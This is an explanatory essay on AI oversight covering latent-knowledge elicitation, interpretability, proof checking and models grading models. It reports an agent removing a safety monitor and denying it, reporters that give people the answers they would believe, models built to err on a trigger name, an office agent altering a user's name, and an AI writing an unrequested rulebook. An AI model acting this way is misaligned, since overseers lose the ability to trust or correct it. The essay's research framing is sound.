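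Copies of a system also fail together. One taxi driver may misunderstand traffic breaks while most others understand them, but all 4,488 Waymo cars needed the same recall. An average over many miles doesn't show this, because a hundred scattered mistakes and a hundred identical ones on the same evening produce the same average.

People can predict an AI system's failures from its track record, rather than from its resemblance to humans, if the system does not change, does a narrow job in familiar conditions, and fails in ways people can count. Much useful AI fits this description, including software that reads one type of medical scan. Resemblance matters most when there is no track record, as when someone gives a new model a task it has never done. People give each other unfamiliar tasks every day, and this works because the other person is also human.

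## Can people supervise a system that understands things differently?

People can supervise such a system if they can check its work without relying on the system's explanation. For example, mathematicians can have a computer check a proof. Supervision is much harder when people have to ask the system what is happening, because training can teach it to give the answer people would believe, even when its information supports a different one.

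### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI protects a diamond in the vault by operating many locks and other devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the current camera footage to predict what the camera would show if the AI carried out a possible plan. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the AI searches for plans that they would approve. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

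Suppose one plan ends with a thief swapping the diamond for a perfect fake. The video still shows a diamond, so people approve the plan. But to predict what the camera would show, the predictor almost certainly had to represent the swap somewhere in its internal state. This is latent knowledge, meaning information a network has but its output does not reveal. If people could extract it by asking "Is the diamond still in the vault?", they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

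So the developers add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, and they train it on cases that people have labelled. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two different reporters could do well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person who saw the video and the plan would believe.

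| What happens | Label from a human observer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A thief visibly carries it off | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

If the developers train only on cases that people can judge correctly, like the first two, both reporters score perfectly and the training doesn't favour the honest one. If they include cases like the swap, the labels are wrong and the training favours the simulator. More human judgements of the same kind therefore can't solve the problem.

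Christiano and colleagues thought it was not obvious which reporter training would produce in practice. Translating the predictor's information may be the easiest way to answer, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening. But simulating a human observer may also be easy for a language model, which has learned a great deal from people's writing about what they believe.

### Trying to get better labels

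Christiano and colleagues looked for labels that would distinguish the two reporters. They started with a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gets some answers wrong. But a reporter could instead copy an ideal observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would do well on every trick a human operator could devise but miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

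AI assistants might teach the operator that physics. This works only if explaining a piece of knowledge is about as easy as learning it through training, and it may not be. Christiano and colleagues compared a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second system could be far harder to build.

Christiano and colleagues also considered letting people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. Translation is simple if the model records what is at every point in space, because people can find the diamond and check whether it is inside the vault. But nobody knows what to look for in a model that divides up the world in a way people never have. They called this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats the world as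 made of. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, such mismatches should be rare.

These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. The researchers rejected a method if they could describe one consistent case, however unlikely, in which it failed. They did this because a method that works on systems at human level might fail soon after systems pass that level, before anyone could replace it. That is a good reason to keep looking for a guarantee, but a weaker reason to ignore methods that work most of the time, since developers still need some way to supervise their present systems.

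### What later work can recover

The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method meant to work without a full translation. Normally, the network predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond will stay where it is. Researchers would identify how the network usually reaches this prediction, then raise an alarm whenever it reaches it another way. They would not need to find the network's concept of tampering. The obvious drawback is false alarms, because an unusual reason for a prediction can be harmless, such as someone having just cleaned the lens.

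Experiments also suggest that a network's internal state can reveal more than its answers do. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Using linear probes on the middle layers, they could usually still extract the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of what the false answers had hidden, measured by how well its scores separated true statements from false ones.

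This is encouraging, but the problem is easier than the vault. The researchers created the false answers themselves and knew the true ones, so they could tell when a probe was working. The models also plainly had the concepts the questions involved. A probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter, because it may track what people would believe even where that differs from the truth.

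False reports are already a practical problem. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Someone must have had another source of information about what the agent did, which the people in the vault example lack.

Developers also monitor the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This can expose a bad plan when the model needs the written steps to carry it out. But the text may leave out what determined the answer, as Claude's account of how it adds two numbers did.

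### Do networks get easier to read as they improve?

Translation should get easier if networks come to use human concepts as they improve. Chris Olah, an early leader in research on what happens inside neural networks, thought this would be true up to a point, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019). Hubinger wrote it after long discussions with Olah, but warned that it was an interpretation of his beliefs.

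On this conjecture, a very simple model is easy to understand because it contains little. A somewhat better model is harder to understand because its concepts are muddled and only partly match ones people would recognise. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, so they get easier to understand again. Models well beyond human ability use better concepts that we lack, and they become steadily harder to understand. If that is right, interpretability research could look most successful shortly before it stops working.

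The evidence for the middle part of this curve is fairly good, because researchers have matched many features and neurons in large language models to recognisable concepts. But their tools have also improved since 2019, so it is hard to tell how much easier the networks themselves have become to interpret. A proper test would apply the same tools to a series of increasingly capable models.

The conjecture also seems to assume that a network learns human concepts before it learns better ones. KataGo became much stronger than any human player without fully acquiring an amateur's concept of a group that can be captured. The transformers that learned planetary orbits don't fit the assumption well either, because the one that predicted best had the less useful concept of force. A single model can probably be easy to understand on one subject and hard to understand on another, especially if its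 abilities are as uneven as those of current language models. Training on human text should help, but training on problems with checkable answers doesn't reward a model for representing the concepts people use.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes what could happen if the pessimists are right, and people build AI systems far more powerful than themselves without a reliable way to translate human concepts into the systems' own. Nobody could then give such a system a goal that refers to what people care about, or tell from its internal state whether that goal is safe. The essay deliberately assumes an extreme failure of translation. The comparisons of networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text suggest a milder one, in which systems share broad categories but organise the details differently. Sharing broad categories might be enough for a question about a diamond,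 but it is less reassuring for a question like whether a patient gave proper consent, where the details often decide the answer.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People may be able to learn concepts that a machine has and they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a chess program that became superhuman by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that only the machine has, whereas most research on the insides of neural networks looks for concepts that people and machines share.

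They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, which has to be useful for some task and contain nothing irrelevant. To find one, they searched for a list of numbers *v*, a direction in the network's internal space, that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to the concept's constraints,

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *v*. Keeping this sum small pushes most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For a concept behind a plan, the constraints require *v* to score the positions in AlphaZero's chosen line of play higher than those in a worse line that it considered.

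Most of the directions found this way would not help a chess player, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if another AI that lacked the concept could learn it from examples and use it.

They then tested four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. The players looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations, and then tried further positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking on that side. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 so it can regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

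Much of what the grandmasters learned seems to have been when to use ideas they already had. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles. They suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero did not develop these expectations because it learned without human games.

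The study compared each of its four players only with his or her own earlier results, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this type of puzzle. It also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers had filtered out whatever another AI couldn't learn. And chess is a favourable case, because the students were among the best players in the world and anyone who doubts a concept can play on and see who wins. Still, the study shows that people can understand some concepts that are missing from human play. For supervision, the harder problem may be time, because a supervisor can't stop to study before every decision the way a grandmaster can spend an afternoon on a handful of positions.

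### Checking without understanding

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science depended on. People had to decide whether to believe the refutation when almost nobody had understood it yet.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Can you satisfy every condition at once? There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs time of at least 2^(*cn*). The new algorithm, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes time of roughly

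2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The factor multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any *c* you choose. But it shrinks very slowly: with base-2 logarithms, and taking the constant hidden in the O as 1, it is still about 0.97 for a million variables, so nobody should expect faster software soon.

OpenAI published a proof in Lean along with the paper. In the week of the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

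Lean checks an argument the same way whether it is alien or familiar to people. 3-SAT shows why checking can take little computation. Finding values that satisfy every condition may take an enormous search, but you can check proposed values quickly by substituting them in.

People still have to understand the statement that the computer checked. If the Lean file defined 3-SAT wrongly, a flawless proof would establish a different theorem from the one intended. (The Lean version here proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, but it still refutes the hypothesis.) Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than following its proof. For the vault, though, getting the statement right would be most of the work, because someone would have to define "the diamond is safe" so exactly that no trick could satisfy the definition.

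Mathematicians, too, have long checked proofs without understanding them. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a graduate student on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. He gave up on fully understanding some other famous theorems, and trusts the people who have read the proofs.

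So the complaint that AI proofs give people no insight may often apply only to first versions. In this case, people began within days to make the result easier to follow, and they already knew it was true. That doesn't guarantee that a proof with 17 million lines will get a readable version.

### Work that no program can check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their open-ended tests, AI agents tried to do research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

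METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found something similar in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR found that progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can mark.

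The lack of a program that can check a model's answers probably explains both its weak performance and the difficulty of supervising it. Such a program can mark answers during training and check the model's work afterwards. Without one, developers have less to train on and supervisors have to rely on human judgement.

In these tests, human judgement was good enough. The reviewers could tell that the papers were bad, and METR's staff could tell that the evaluations were useless. Supervision gets harder if models improve until their mistakes are too subtle for experts to find, or if developers train models on the experts' approval, which would reward work that merely looks good to them. A program can do some of the checking, such as rerunning the calculations in a research paper and confirming that the sources it cites exist, but someone still has to decide whether the question was worth asking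 and whether the experiment answers it.

### Models that check other models

When there is too much work for people to check, developers can have one model check another. This helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, the second checker adds nothing.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a way to measure this. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the measure asks how much more they agree than their accuracy would lead you to expect. For a multiple-choice question, let *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) be the probabilities that the two models give to option *o*. The observed agreement *A* is the average over all the questions of

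Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*),

which is the chance that both models would pick the same option. If the models have average accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and every question has *k* options, the agreement expected from independent models is

*E* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1).

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option. The similarity is then

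κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Here is what it gives for two imaginary models that each get 80 questions out of 100 right, with four options per question:

| How the mistakes overlap | Agreement | κ | Of the first model's 20 mistakes, how many the second disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 60% | −0.15 | 20 |
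| Independently | 65% | 0 | About 19 |
| Same questions, same wrong answers | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The two models are equally accurate in every row, so a developer can't judge from accuracy alone whether one would be a good check on the other.

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also had models grade other models' answers. One of Google's Gemma 2 models, for example, graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models. The graders tended to favour models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. So a grader may be most lenient towards the mistakes it would make itself.

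Mistaken or debatable official answers could explain part of the trend. As models improve, questions with such answers will make up more of the ones they still get wrong, and good models might agree on a "wrong" answer because it is right. The measure doesn't allow for this. The models also date from around 2024. But there are good reasons to expect shared mistakes. Companies train similar networks on much of the same text, and Claude and Gemini tended to match people well or badly on the same psychology experiments.

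Human supervisors make different mistakes than models do, as with the car wash question, so even a person less capable than the model can catch some errors that a second model would miss. Developers lose that advantage if they hand all of the checking to models.

### What instructions leave out

Supervision also includes telling a system what to do. People give short instructions because they rely on common sense to fill in the rest. If you ask an assistant to book the cheapest flight to a meeting in Boston, you don't add that it should land before the meeting, or that you would rather pay $20 more than spend a night in an airport. No list of such conditions would be complete. The office agent that changed a user's name to that of the colleague it needed probably didn't break any instruction, because nobody thinks to forbid that.

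OpenAI has moved further towards relying on a model's judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in those situations.

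OpenAI's new Model Spec describes two ways a model can go wrong when interpreting instructions. It warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, where they most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user wants to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have already made. The Spec also tells models to support human oversight and correction, and to ask for clarification where they need it.

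This is a sensible compromise for an assistant that shares our common sense. An assistant that doesn't will fill the gaps in its own way, and it will have more gaps to fill if it has more freedom to use judgement. Going back to literal instructions wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would still have to decide what the words cover. OpenAI accepts that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin reports, and is testing new ways to train them on its values.

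Mowshowitz generally likes the document but criticises many of its new examples because several principles already support their answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the principles conflict. The vault raises the same problem, because people can label only the clear cases with confidence, and models with quite different ideas of what people want can agree on all of them.

Asking for clarification helps only if a model notices that something is unclear. The models that recommended walking to the car wash did not ask where the car was, and Claude Fable 5.2 apparently wrote its rulebook without checking whether Mollick wanted one.
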